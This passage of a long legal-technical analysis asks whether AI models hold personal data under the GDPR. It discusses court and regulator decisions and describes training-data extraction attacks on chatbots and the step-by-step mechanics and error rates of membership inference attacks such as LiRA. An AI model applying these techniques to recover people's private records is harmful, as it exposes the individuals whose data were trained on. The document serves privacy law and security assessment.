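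For the third step, Rosenthal asked GPT-4o for the birthday of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. At three randomness settings, the model gave the 9th, 14th and 3rd of October 1987. He concluded that it had some association between Schrems and that month and year but was guessing the day. When he asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the model favoured the 11th, so the answer may depend on which form of a name the user types.

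Rosenthal's test is a sensible way to check a famous person's birthday, but a poor way to detect leaks. The memorized passage that Hayes and colleagues studied had only a 16.2% chance of appearing on each query, so the test might wrongly classify it as a guess. The test can also wrongly classify a guess as memorized. A model that has learned a university's first-name-dot-surname pattern will give a professor's email address every time without having memorized it.

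The second step also has a weakness, because an extraction attack doesn't have to name anyone. VISCHER suggests that the provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about public figures but not about everyone else, at least until such prompts occur. Yet researchers extracted personal details from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat one word, and they had never heard of the people concerned. The role of interest is also less certain than that of ability, because Rosenthal infers it from the word "reasonably" and concedes that the 2023 judgment did not define that term.

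The EU Court returned to the subject in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the names on some of the comments with codes and sent those comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the list that linked the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

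The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for every person in every case. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB could identify them, and the Court assessed the SRB's duty to inform them from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. The Court also repeated that data from which one holder can't identify anyone can become personal data when that holder passes them to someone who can. The case arose under a regulation for EU institutions that defines personal data the same way as the GDPR. The Commission's proposed amendment to the GDPR would add a version of this approach to that definition.

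The judgment supports VISCHER's basic claim that the answer depends on who holds the data, and it makes it harder to argue that a model is personal data for everyone who stores a copy. It is less helpful to a developer who runs a public chatbot or publishes a model. Deloitte lacked a list that the SRB kept under its own control, but anyone can prompt a public chatbot or a published model. If the output gives a full name, phone number and address, the reader can identify the person without a list.

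### When somebody publishes a new attack

Suppose a developer tests its model in January, extracts nothing and documents the model as anonymous. In June, researchers publish an attack that recovers phone numbers within twenty queries. The model's parameters have not changed since January, but the means of extracting data from them may have.

The French regulator CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) identifies two ways a model assessed as anonymous can later be found to contain personal data. The developer may have missed an existing weakness, in which case the model was never anonymous. Or extraction techniques may have improved since the assessment, in which case the assessment could have been correct at the time, but the developer can't rely on it once a new attack becomes a means that people are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB's factors support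 this, as they include both current technology and its development.

Not every published attack has this effect. One that needs 10^21 queries, or half of a patient's file to start with, may pose no realistic threat. Publication still matters, because someone without the expertise to invent an attack may be able to download one. A developer can block the attack on a chatbot it hosts, but it can't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has a copy.

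The CNIL tells a developer in this position to prevent further exploitation of the weakness, investigate whether anyone has already used it, and consider whether a personal data breach has occurred. It adds that a breach doesn't necessarily put the developer at fault. The developer may avoid liability if the original analysis was sound, nobody could have foreseen the new technique, and the developer responded properly. In a serious case, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

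The French guidance also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. A company can put a non-anonymous model behind filters, access limits and protections against copying. If attack tests show that users have an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data, their use of the system can fall outside the GDPR, though the GDPR still applies to the model itself. If an attack defeated the filters, the GDPR would apply to the use of the system again.

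### What copyright courts have decided

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions a week apart about whether a model contains the works used to train it. Both had to decide what "storing" a work in a model means, though neither applied data protection law.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court considered the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had obtained them almost word for word from ChatGPT with prompts as simple as a request for a song's refrain. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court held that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. It found that both the model and its outputs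 infringed copyright.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court considered the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped a key part of its case because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the United Kingdom. One remaining issue was whether the model was an "infringing copy" under UK copyright law. The judge held that it was not, because its parameters were the product of learned patterns and did not store any of the works.

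In *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons uses the English reasoning and the Hamburg paper to argue that language models don't memorize specific data. It criticizes the Munich court for comparing a model to an MP3 file, because an MP3 always plays the same song while a model's output depends on probabilities. But the English ruling, in Getty's case, concerned an image generator, so it can't establish what a language model has retained. Probabilistic output also doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a model that reproduces a passage in one query out of six must still get it from somewhere.

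Both disputes have continued. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court that first decided that case again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Mambo No. 5". The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that this judgment was not yet final either.

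Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing the following year. The appeal may not resolve the disagreement about storage, because Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025), so it could win even if the model stores no images.

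Part of the Munich reasoning also applies to personal data. If a model outputs a long, distinctive text in response to a simple prompt, a court can infer that the model contains the text without knowing which parameters hold it. A patient whose medical notes appeared in a chatbot's answer could make the same argument. Coincidence is harder to rule out for a phone number, which is much shorter. The English ruling applies less well, because copyright protects a particular expression, while the GDPR protects information about a person in any wording. A model may therefore reveal someone's diagnosis without copying any protected text.

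### The four cases

The professor's email address is personal data when the chatbot displays it, even on Hamburg's view. If the model only guessed the address from the university's usual pattern, the output doesn't prove that the model contained it. If the model memorized it, the model fails the EDPB's test, because anyone might ask for a professor's contact details. Although the professor chose to publish the address, public information about a person is still personal data. On the relative view, the chatbot's provider should probably expect such questions, but a company that uses the same model only to translate machine manuals doesn't have to.

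In the hospital example, an outsider has already obtained part of a patient's record from the model, so the hospital could hardly claim that the likelihood of extracting that patient's data is insignificant. If the hospital had replaced names with codes before fine-tuning, the output might not be personal data for an outsider who can't identify the patient, following *EDPS v SRB*, although a rare illness and an exact admission date may be enough to identify someone. The hospital can still link the output to the patient because it has the original notes. Hamburg's commissioner would say that the model stores no personal data but would still apply the GDPR to its output, so the hospital would have to consider a breach even on that view.

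The HIV clinic's model has the most uncertain status because it has output no records. Hamburg's commissioner argues that membership inference reveals information about the training set, not about what the model stores. But the EDPB lists membership inference as a realistic way to infer information from a model and expects developers to test for it. The CNIL likewise calls for attack tests on a model that predicts lung cancer, in case its scores reveal which patients have the disease. VISCHER generally plays down these attacks but makes an exception for confidential training data, which would cover a list of HIV patients. If the tester's method is reliable, the clinic would struggle to call its model anonymous under the EDPB's test.

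Whether the model contains the private phone number as personal data depends on how much effort it takes to extract. If a home computer can produce the number and its owner's name in 17 queries, the open-weight model is not anonymous under the EDPB's test. The developer's filters are irrelevant because they don't come with the download. If it takes 10^21 queries, extraction is impractical. In the 17-query case, VISCHER's approach assesses each party separately. Someone who stores the file and never runs it may hold no personal data, while the tester who extracts the number does. The developer may have disclosed the number by giving the model to people who could run it, even without knowing the number was there.

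## Whether extraction is a breach of security

Where a model holds personal data, extracting them is a personal data breach under Article 4(12) of the GDPR only if a breach of security led to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, the data. No regulator or court appears to have decided whether extraction from a model meets this definition. The better view is that it usually does when an outsider obtains data that the controller never meant to release, even if the outsider only asked an ordinary question. The argument is weaker when the person the data describe had already published them, and it fails when the controller commissioned the extraction as a test and the tester kept to the agreed terms.

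### The argument that extraction is a breach

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk. According to the EDPB, they must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. For a system built on a model that contains personal data, the CNIL lists measures such as restricting access, modifying outputs, encrypting the model, logging its use and requiring strong authentication.

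The argument has three steps:

1. The controller had a duty to keep the data in the model secure.
2. The attack defeated a safeguard.
3. The attacker obtained data they were not entitled to have.

In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a website's search box and the site returns other customers' records. This is generally considered a breach, even though the website's software only follows the instructions it receives. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT fits this pattern, because it got around the chatbot's training and extracted strangers' contact details.

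Article 32 has limited bearing on the definition of a breach because it concerns the quality of the controller's security measures, while Article 4(12) concerns an event. In December 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, although the controller has to prove that it was adequate. A developer can therefore comply with Article 32 and still suffer a breach. A hospital that leaves a model unprotected may infringe Article 32 even if nobody extracts anything from it.

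### When the model answers an ordinary question

A user who asks for a sample invoice and gets a real plumber's number has not defeated any safeguard. If "breach of security" means that someone overcame a protective measure, this disclosure is not a breach. A reasonable argument for this narrow reading is that the legislators could have left out the words "a breach of security leading to" if every unauthorised disclosure were a breach.

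The EDPB's guidelines support a broader reading. In one example, a third party tells a company that they accidentally received the data of one of its customers, and provides evidence. The EDPB calls this clear evidence of a confidentiality breach, even though the recipient attacked nothing. A power failure that makes personal data unavailable can also be a breach, but planned maintenance that does so is not a breach of security.

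The controller chose the maintenance but not the power failure. This suggests a reading of "breach of security" that requires no attacker but excludes results the controller intended. A data broker that sells phone numbers with no legal basis has infringed the GDPR, but it has not suffered a breach, because it meant to disclose them. The chatbot's developer never decided to give out the plumber's number, so on this reading the disclosure was accidental and can be a breach.

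Whether extraction is a breach of security depends on whether the controller meant the person who extracted the data to receive it. A developer might argue that regurgitation is how a language model normally works, but that doesn't rule out a breach. An email program also works normally when it completes an address wrongly and a clinic sends a test result to the wrong person.

Knowing about the risk in advance doesn't help the developer either. If a hospital's website shows patients the wrong record once in every 10,000 logins, those errors are breaches even if the hospital expected them. Having known about them would also make the hospital's security harder to defend under Article 32.

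A better objection is about causation, because the definition requires a security failure that leads to the disclosure. Such a failure is easy to identify when an intruder uses a stolen password. But a model may regurgitate a phone number because the developer left duplicates in the training set or trained on data it should have removed. The developer could call these design faults rather than security failures. Design faults fall under Article 25, the GDPR's rule on data protection by design and by default.

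The two articles overlap, however, because a controller's own internal processing can cause a security incident. In the CNIL's view, a provider's security obligations include regularly checking whether people can extract data from a model. Failing to remove patients' names before training could therefore be a fault of both design and security.

It may still be hard to say which measure would have prevented a particular output. Barberá and Popa-Fabre note that language models strain security duties because their behaviour in use is not fully predictable. They were writing about Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, but the same difficulty arises under the GDPR. It gives a careful developer a defence to a charge of inadequate security, but the disclosure is still accidental.

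### When there is no safeguard to defeat

The EDPB's guidelines imply that a developer can have a breach even if its model has no filters, query limits or training against disclosure. They warn that an unreported breach may reveal "an absence of existing security measures", which makes sense only if a controller with no measures can have a breach. If a breach required someone to defeat a safeguard, the developer with the worst security would also have the fewest breaches to report.

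Open-weight models are a harder case because the developer publishes the whole model on purpose, and a tester who runs it at home never touches the developer's computers. But choosing to publish the parameters does not mean choosing to publish every phone number that someone can recover from them. If a town council publishes a spreadsheet and forgets that it contains a hidden column of home addresses, it has disclosed those addresses by accident. The breach happens when the council publishes the file, and a reader who later reveals the column only discovers the breach.

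Personal data memorized by a model is only partly comparable to a hidden column in a spreadsheet. Anyone who knows spreadsheets can reveal a hidden column in seconds, while extracting a number from a model may take skill, computing power and thousands of queries. The comparison is a good one if extraction takes 17 queries on a home computer. If extraction is unrealistic, the developer may not have disclosed any personal data.

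### Who is unauthorised

A person may have permission to use a system without having permission to receive everything it can produce. A bank customer may use a cash machine, but if the screen shows another customer's balance, the bank has disclosed that balance to an unauthorised person. Likewise, a chatbot that anyone may query can disclose personal data to a user who is not authorised to receive it. Whether a tester has permission to access a computer is a separate question under computer-crime law, and the answer may differ.

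The EDPB describes unauthorised or unlawful processing broadly, including both disclosure to recipients who are not authorised to receive the data and "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". That wording could cover every disclosure without a legal basis, whoever receives the data. It would be too broad as the whole test for a personal data breach, because many ordinary infringements would qualify. However, there must also be a breach of security.

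*Large language models and data protection*, an explainer by the British campaign group Privacy International, likens prompts to unpredictable database lookups and argues that developers have minimal control over what comes out. It also says that filters are always open to attack and so can't adequately prevent the output of personal data. Its argument about control supports the view that opening a chatbot to the public doesn't authorise the public to receive any particular person's data, because a developer can't approve the release of data it doesn't know the model holds.

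The claim about filters is too strong if it means that filters make no difference, because Ahmed and colleagues needed thousands of altered prompts to get even a small part of a novel from GPT-4.1.

Many providers' terms of service forbid users to extract data. Such a term helps show that an attacker was unauthorised, but a breach can occur even if no term was broken. The user with the sample invoice, for example, broke no rule but still had no right to the plumber's number. A contract is also no substitute for technical protection. The CNIL says legal and contractual limits on the use of a model complement anonymisation but can't replace it.

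#### Tests that the developer commissions

If a developer hires a security firm to attack its model, the firm's access to the data it extracts is authorised, as long as the firm stays within the agreed scope and the developer has a legal basis for the test. The same applies to an employee who tests the model as part of their job. Treating every test that extracts personal data as a breach would be strange, since the CNIL considers attack tests necessary for most models trained on personal data.

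In one of the CNIL's examples, a hospital takes a model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports. When the hospital tests the result, simple queries extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital may then stop and assume that all the training data are equally exposed, or it may run harder attacks to find out whether the medical reports are also exposed. The CNIL presents the hospital's test as a stage in assessing the model and doesn't treat it as a breach.

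But a commissioned test can uncover a breach that has already happened. If the model has been in public use for six months, the query that worked for the security firm may also have worked for a stranger. This is one reason to follow the CNIL's advice to investigate whether anyone has already exploited the weakness. The firm can also cause a new breach, for example by accidentally posting the extracted records online.

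An independent researcher is different because the controller never chose to share the data with them. Good intentions may reduce the risk to the people concerned, but they don't make the disclosure authorised. If a finder returns a lost medical file to the hospital, the hospital has still lost control of it for a time. A developer that publicly invites people to test its models could argue that it authorised the access in advance. That would depend on the invitation's terms, because permission to look for weaknesses doesn't necessarily cover collecting real people's records.

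### Public data and the Facebook scraping cases

The EDPB gives public data as an example of a breach that may not need reporting, because disclosing personal data that are already publicly available may pose no likely risk to the person. The example concerns the duty to notify, so it implies that disclosing public data can still be a breach. The EDPB doesn't explain there what counts as public. A phone number may have been on a page that its owner deleted years ago, or in a document that nobody could have found by searching for the owner's name.

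Two decisions about Facebook deal with a similar problem, scraping, which is the automated collection of data from websites. Facebook's contact import tool let users upload phone numbers from their devices and find the matching profiles. From January 2018 to September 2019, unknown people uploaded randomly generated numbers. When a number matched an account, they copied the data they could see on the profile and added the number to it. In April 2021, the data of about 533 million users appeared online.

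The Facebook scrapers used a tool that was open to every user and worked as designed. They didn't need to know whom they were looking for, just as an attacker can extract personal data from a model without naming anyone. If this kind of scraping is a breach of security, extraction through ordinary queries probably is too.

#### The Irish decision

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022), which supervises Facebook's owner Meta in the EU, opened an inquiry in April 2021 after media reports about the dataset. It examined Facebook's search function and the contact import tools in Messenger and Instagram, and fined Meta €265 million. The EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook “Data Scraping” inquiry* (2022) lists infringements of Articles 25(1) and 25(2), the rules on data protection by design and by default, but none of the security or notification rules.

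A developer could use this decision to argue that when an open tool reveals too much, the problem is a design fault and not a breach of security. The decision supports that argument only weakly, because a finding under Article 25 doesn't require the regulator to rule out a breach. But it does show that a regulator can impose a very large fine for this kind of leak without deciding whether it was a breach.

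#### The German ruling

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VI ZR 10/24* (2024), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, concerned one of the affected users. He had made his phone number visible only to himself, but had left a separate setting at its default, which let anyone find his profile by entering the number. The scrapers linked his number to his name, gender, user ID and workplace. He claimed at least €1,000, and said that Meta had told neither him nor the regulator about the incident. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne dismissed his claim.

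The Bundesgerichtshof sent most of the case back to Cologne. It held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be compensable damage under the GDPR. The user didn't have to show that anyone had misused his data or that he had suffered any further noticeable harm. The court suggested that about €100 could be adequate for the loss of control alone, and more if he proved psychological effects beyond the usual annoyance.

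Several parts of the judgment bear on extraction:

- **Disclosure.** The court said that Meta itself had processed the data during the scraping, including by disclosing them and making them available. A chatbot provider would therefore struggle to argue that only the attacker did anything with the data.
- **Security.** The Cologne court had not decided whether Meta infringed Article 32 or any other provision. The Bundesgerichtshof assumed an infringement for the purposes of the appeal and sent that question back too.
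- **Notification.** The claim that Meta should have reported the incident failed because any failure to report had not caused the damage. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether Meta had a duty to report.
- **Public data.** The user's name, gender and user ID were always visible on Facebook. The Cologne court thought he had agreed to this by accepting the terms of use. The Bundesgerichtshof wanted to know whether he had validly consented to their being public in combination with the phone number search.

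The last point is useful for models that combine scattered data. A woman's name may be on her employer's website, and her phone number may be in an old classified advertisement that doesn't name her. Someone who has both pages may still not know that the number is hers. If a model connects the two correctly, its output reveals something that neither page did. But the connection may be a guess, and if so, the output is poor evidence of extraction. Facebook's tool matched numbers to accounts in its own records, so the scrapers had no reason to doubt the matches.

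The harm may also differ. The scraped Facebook data were posted online, where anyone could copy them, whereas a researcher who extracts one phone number may tell only the developer. The Bundesgerichtshof told the lower court to estimate damages by considering how sensitive the data are, how many people could receive them, how long the loss of control lasts, and whether the person can regain control, for example by changing their number. These factors would usually lead to a smaller award for an isolated extraction than for the Facebook leak, unless the extracted data included something like a medical record.

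The court also said that Facebook's default setting did not meet Article 25(2), which requires that, by default, personal data don't become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person takes some action. The Cologne court still had to check whether the user had consented. A private individual whose number comes out of a public chatbot could make the same argument, since they took no action to make the number available there. That claim might succeed without proof of a breach of security, but an infringement of Article 25 doesn't by itself require the developer to notify anyone.

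The user had also asked the court to forbid Meta from making his data accessible to "unauthorised third parties" through the import tool without the security measures that current technology allowed. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this request as too vague to enforce. Anyone who wants a court to stop a chatbot from leaking data will probably have to describe the conduct more precisely, for example as giving out a particular phone number when asked about its owner.

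### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, banned the service from processing Italian users' data. It lifted the ban in April after OpenAI agreed to changes, but continued to investigate. In November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and order a six-month public information campaign. *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) described this as the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR.

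The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March leak to it, a report Article 33 requires. It fined OpenAI for this and for training without an identified legal basis, informing users poorly, lacking age checks and failing to carry out an earlier information campaign. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) describes the fine as a single penalty for all of these, so the case doesn't show how large the fine would have been for the unreported leak alone.

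A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 solely on jurisdictional grounds. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and in February 2024 Ireland's regulator became the lead authority for OpenAI in the EU. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the unfinished case to Ireland, and it didn't consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) said the ruling overturned the decision's substance, but it was published the day after the ruling, before the court's full reasoning became public in May.

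The finding about the unreported leak therefore has no legal force, although the court didn't reject it on the merits. PPC Land notes that the issue now falls, at least in principle, to the Irish regulator.

Even if the fine had survived, it would not have settled whether extraction is a breach. The service showed conversation titles from users' accounts to the wrong people. The model had not memorized the titles during training, and nobody needed a special prompt to obtain them. The case does support one part of the argument, because the Garante treated the leak as a reportable breach even though nobody had attacked the system. A court could accept that and still treat regurgitation from a model's parameters differently.

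### South Korea's case against Scatter Lab

In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. The company built it using about 9.4 billion private messages from some 600,000 people. They had uploaded their conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk to the company's other apps, one of which analysed the messages to estimate how much a partner liked the user. After the launch, people complained that Luda sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses.

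In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, on Scatter Lab. It mainly found that the company had used private messages from users of the other apps for a new purpose, building a chatbot, without their valid consent. The commission also penalised the company for posting some of the messages on the software-sharing site GitHub with identifying details still in them.

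Unlike the language models in the extraction studies, Luda chose its replies from a store of about 100 million real sentences written by women in their twenties. If it gave out someone's address, the address could have come directly from that store, so there was no need to ask whether the model's parameters contained it. The decision was also made under South Korean law, which has its own rules on leaks. It is best read as a decision about misuse of training data, with a separate disclosure on GitHub that required no attack on the chatbot.

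### The nearest thing to an official answer

The French guidance comes closest to classifying extraction as a breach. The CNIL's instruction to consider whether a breach has occurred leaves the question open, but its note on fault refers to cases in which extraction "is described as a data breach". The CNIL evidently believes that extraction can be a breach, even when someone uses a new technique to extract personal data from a model that the provider had good reason to consider anonymous.

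This guidance comes from one regulator and is not a ruling on a real incident. It doesn't cover whether extracting data with an ordinary question counts as a breach, or how to treat extraction by a researcher the developer didn't invite. Other regulators have focused on how developers obtained their training data. For example, according to PPC Land, Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

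### Applying the definition to the four cases

If a chatbot gives out an email address that a professor put on a university page, that is probably not a breach. The professor put it there so that people could find it, and a chatbot that answers questions about academics is doing roughly what its provider intends. The provider may still need a legal basis for processing the address, but lacking one would be an infringement rather than a breach. The answer could change if the professor had removed the address after receiving threats and the chatbot kept giving it out, because the provider could no longer rely on the professor's decision to publish it.

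Extracting the patient's record is the clearest breach. The hospital built its model to help staff draft summaries and never meant it to show a patient's notes to anyone not involved in that patient's care. Extraction is a breach whether the person used an elaborate attack or just asked for an example of a discharge letter. A nurse from another ward could also be an unauthorised recipient, even with a valid login. If the hospital had hired the person to test the model, their access would normally be authorised, but the hospital would still have to check whether anyone else had obtained the record.

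In the case of the private phone number, releasing the open-weight model is probably the breach, provided that extraction is realistic. A court that requires someone to defeat a safeguard would find no breach, because the tester did not defeat one. It might instead treat the release as a design fault under Article 25.

The timing of the breach is less clear if extraction became practical only after the release. The EDPB treats a controller's loss of an encrypted file as a breach even while nobody can read the file, and the risk changes if someone later finds a flaw in the encryption. This is only a partial comparison for a model, because a file that its owner can decrypt contains personal data from the start. A model from which nobody could realistically extract anything may have been anonymous when the developer released it, in which case the breach could not have happened until the new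 attack appeared.

There may have been a breach of security at the HIV clinic even though its tester sent ordinary inputs to the model and received ordinary predictions. The clinic never meant its model to reveal who its patients were, and the tester had no authority to find out. But the model didn't output any of the patient's record, so the clinic could argue that it disclosed no personal data and that the tester only inferred who was a patient.

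## Whether membership inference discloses personal data

When a tester runs a membership inference attack on a model trained on an HIV clinic's patient records, the tester gets a probability that a certain person's record was in the training set, but no text from the record. Whether the clinic has disclosed personal data depends on how reliable that probability is and what it reveals about the person. An attack on a chatbot trained on the web usually reveals very little, but an attack on a small model fine-tuned on one clinic's patient records can reveal far more.

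### How the attack works

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of data. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a text. Training lowers the loss on the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used differences between how models behave on their training data and on other data to attack models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Some of these models were trained on hospital discharge records.

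The simplest attack labels every record with a loss below some threshold as a member of the training set. But some records are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, such as a discharge letter made up of stock phrases. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members.

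Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), allows for the difficulty of each record:

1. The attacker trains many reference models similar to the target, some with the record in their training data and some without it.
2. The attacker measures each reference model's loss on the record and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of the rest.
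3. The attacker measures the target's loss on the record and calculates how likely that loss is under each curve.

The result is the ratio Λ = p(loss | trained on the record) / p(loss | not trained on it). A Λ of 10 means the observed loss is ten times as likely if the target model trained on the record as if it did not. The attacker classifies the record as part of the training data if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

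An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it labels as members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. A stricter threshold for labeling someone a member lowers both. Carlini and colleagues argue that the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate matters most for privacy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of patients with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else is right only 50.05% of the time, but it seriously violates the privacy of the patients it identifies.

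### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a tester runs it on 100,000 people. The value of a positive result depends on how many of them were members:

| Share of candidates who were members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person was a member |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
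| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |

If π is the share of members, the chance in the last column is π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 100 here, so odds of 1 to 999 become 100 to 999, or a chance of about 9%. A negative result is much weaker evidence because the attack misses 90% of members. It lowers a 50% chance of membership only to about 47%.

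The starting share depends on what the tester already knows. Someone who picks names from a phone book might start at 1 in 1,000. An employer who has seen an employee enter the clinic's building might start at 1 in 2, and a positive result would then make the employer almost certain.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that a positive result is less reliable when developers use standard methods to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. They tested the attack on an image classifier trained this way, and set the attack's threshold without access to the classifier's training data. A positive result was right 91% of the time on average if 10% of the candidates were in the training data, and 67% if 1% were. They argue that this uncertainty gives people plausible deniability, but accept that someone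 could still use a list of likely members to choose whom to investigate further.

### How well it works on language models

Researchers often compare attacks by their AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run the LiRA attack on language models of up to about a billion parameters. When they trained each target model for one pass over a training set of about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one model, a single pass over a smaller training set gave an AUC of about 0.75, and ten passes over the full set gave about 0.8.

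The same experiments showed that a model can resist extraction and still be vulnerable to membership inference. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of these with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A clinic that tests its model only for extraction could therefore miss leaks through membership inference.

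Some earlier studies reported better results because they compared old documents with new ones. A 2016 article and a 2023 article mention different events, so a program can often tell them apart without using the model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members more closely and tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. The best average AUC was 0.68. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no attack on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters had an AUC significantly above chance.

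Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled test, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated one stage of OLMo 2's training with the same data in the same order, but added one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The attack could then use the original model as a reference, which was closer to the retrained model than any reference a real attacker could have. Even so, with one threshold for all documents and a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. At these rates, if 0.2% of the documents tested were in the training data, more than 99 in 100 positive results would be wrong.

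Some documents were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the attack found 52% of short posts from the question site Stack Exchange. It also found 79% of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on a collection. A person who has written dozens of forum posts may therefore be easier to detect than someone who has written only one, if the tester can find suitable posts for comparison.

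Fine-tuned models are much more exposed, because developers often train them several times on a small dataset. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used the model from before fine-tuning as their only reference. They checked whether fine-tuning had made the correct token more likely in places where the fine-tuned model still predicted the wrong one. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, their attack identified 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at 0.1%, slightly better than the attack in the table.

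On news articles, the attack found 82.6% of members when the researchers had fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters, but only 1.5% when they had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Medical results are more modest so far. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025) reports "limited but measurable" leakage in preliminary tests. Most of these attacks need the model's token probabilities. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but a clinic can withhold them from users of its own system.

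### Why it can't prove that a model trained on a record

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a positive result is not sound evidence against the developer of a large commercial model. The accuser must show that the result would be unlikely if the model had not trained on the record. That requires a false positive rate for this particular record, which the accuser could measure only by retraining the model many times without that record. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training set and couldn't afford the retraining.

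Testing the attack on other documents doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne", and that a developer had removed every page of the books from its training set. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" because it had trained on reviews and fan sites. Banaei and colleagues found that adding scientific papers to the training data also made similar, unseen papers easier to predict. This gain was almost twice the extra gain from training on a paper itself. Likewise, if someone's test results resemble those of the HIV clinic's patients, the attack could identify that person as a patient even though they never were one.

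Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of a long passage as proof that a model was trained on it. They also accept evidence from a watermark added to a text before publication, or from a planted canary, which is a string chosen at random from N equally likely ones. If the model ranks the canary among the k most likely of those N strings, the false positive rate is at most k/N. A place in the top 10 out of 1,000 therefore gives a rate of at most 1%. Patients can rarely plant anything in their own records, though a clinic could do so to audit its model.

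The argument is convincing for lawsuits against developers who keep their training data secret. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, a German research centre's report of a talk by the computer scientist Ivan Habernal, similarly distinguishes evidence from definitive proof. But the argument gives the clinic's patients little protection, because an employer can act on a strong suspicion without proof. A regulator can ask the clinic whether the person was in the training set, and the clinic can look it up.

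### When the result is personal data

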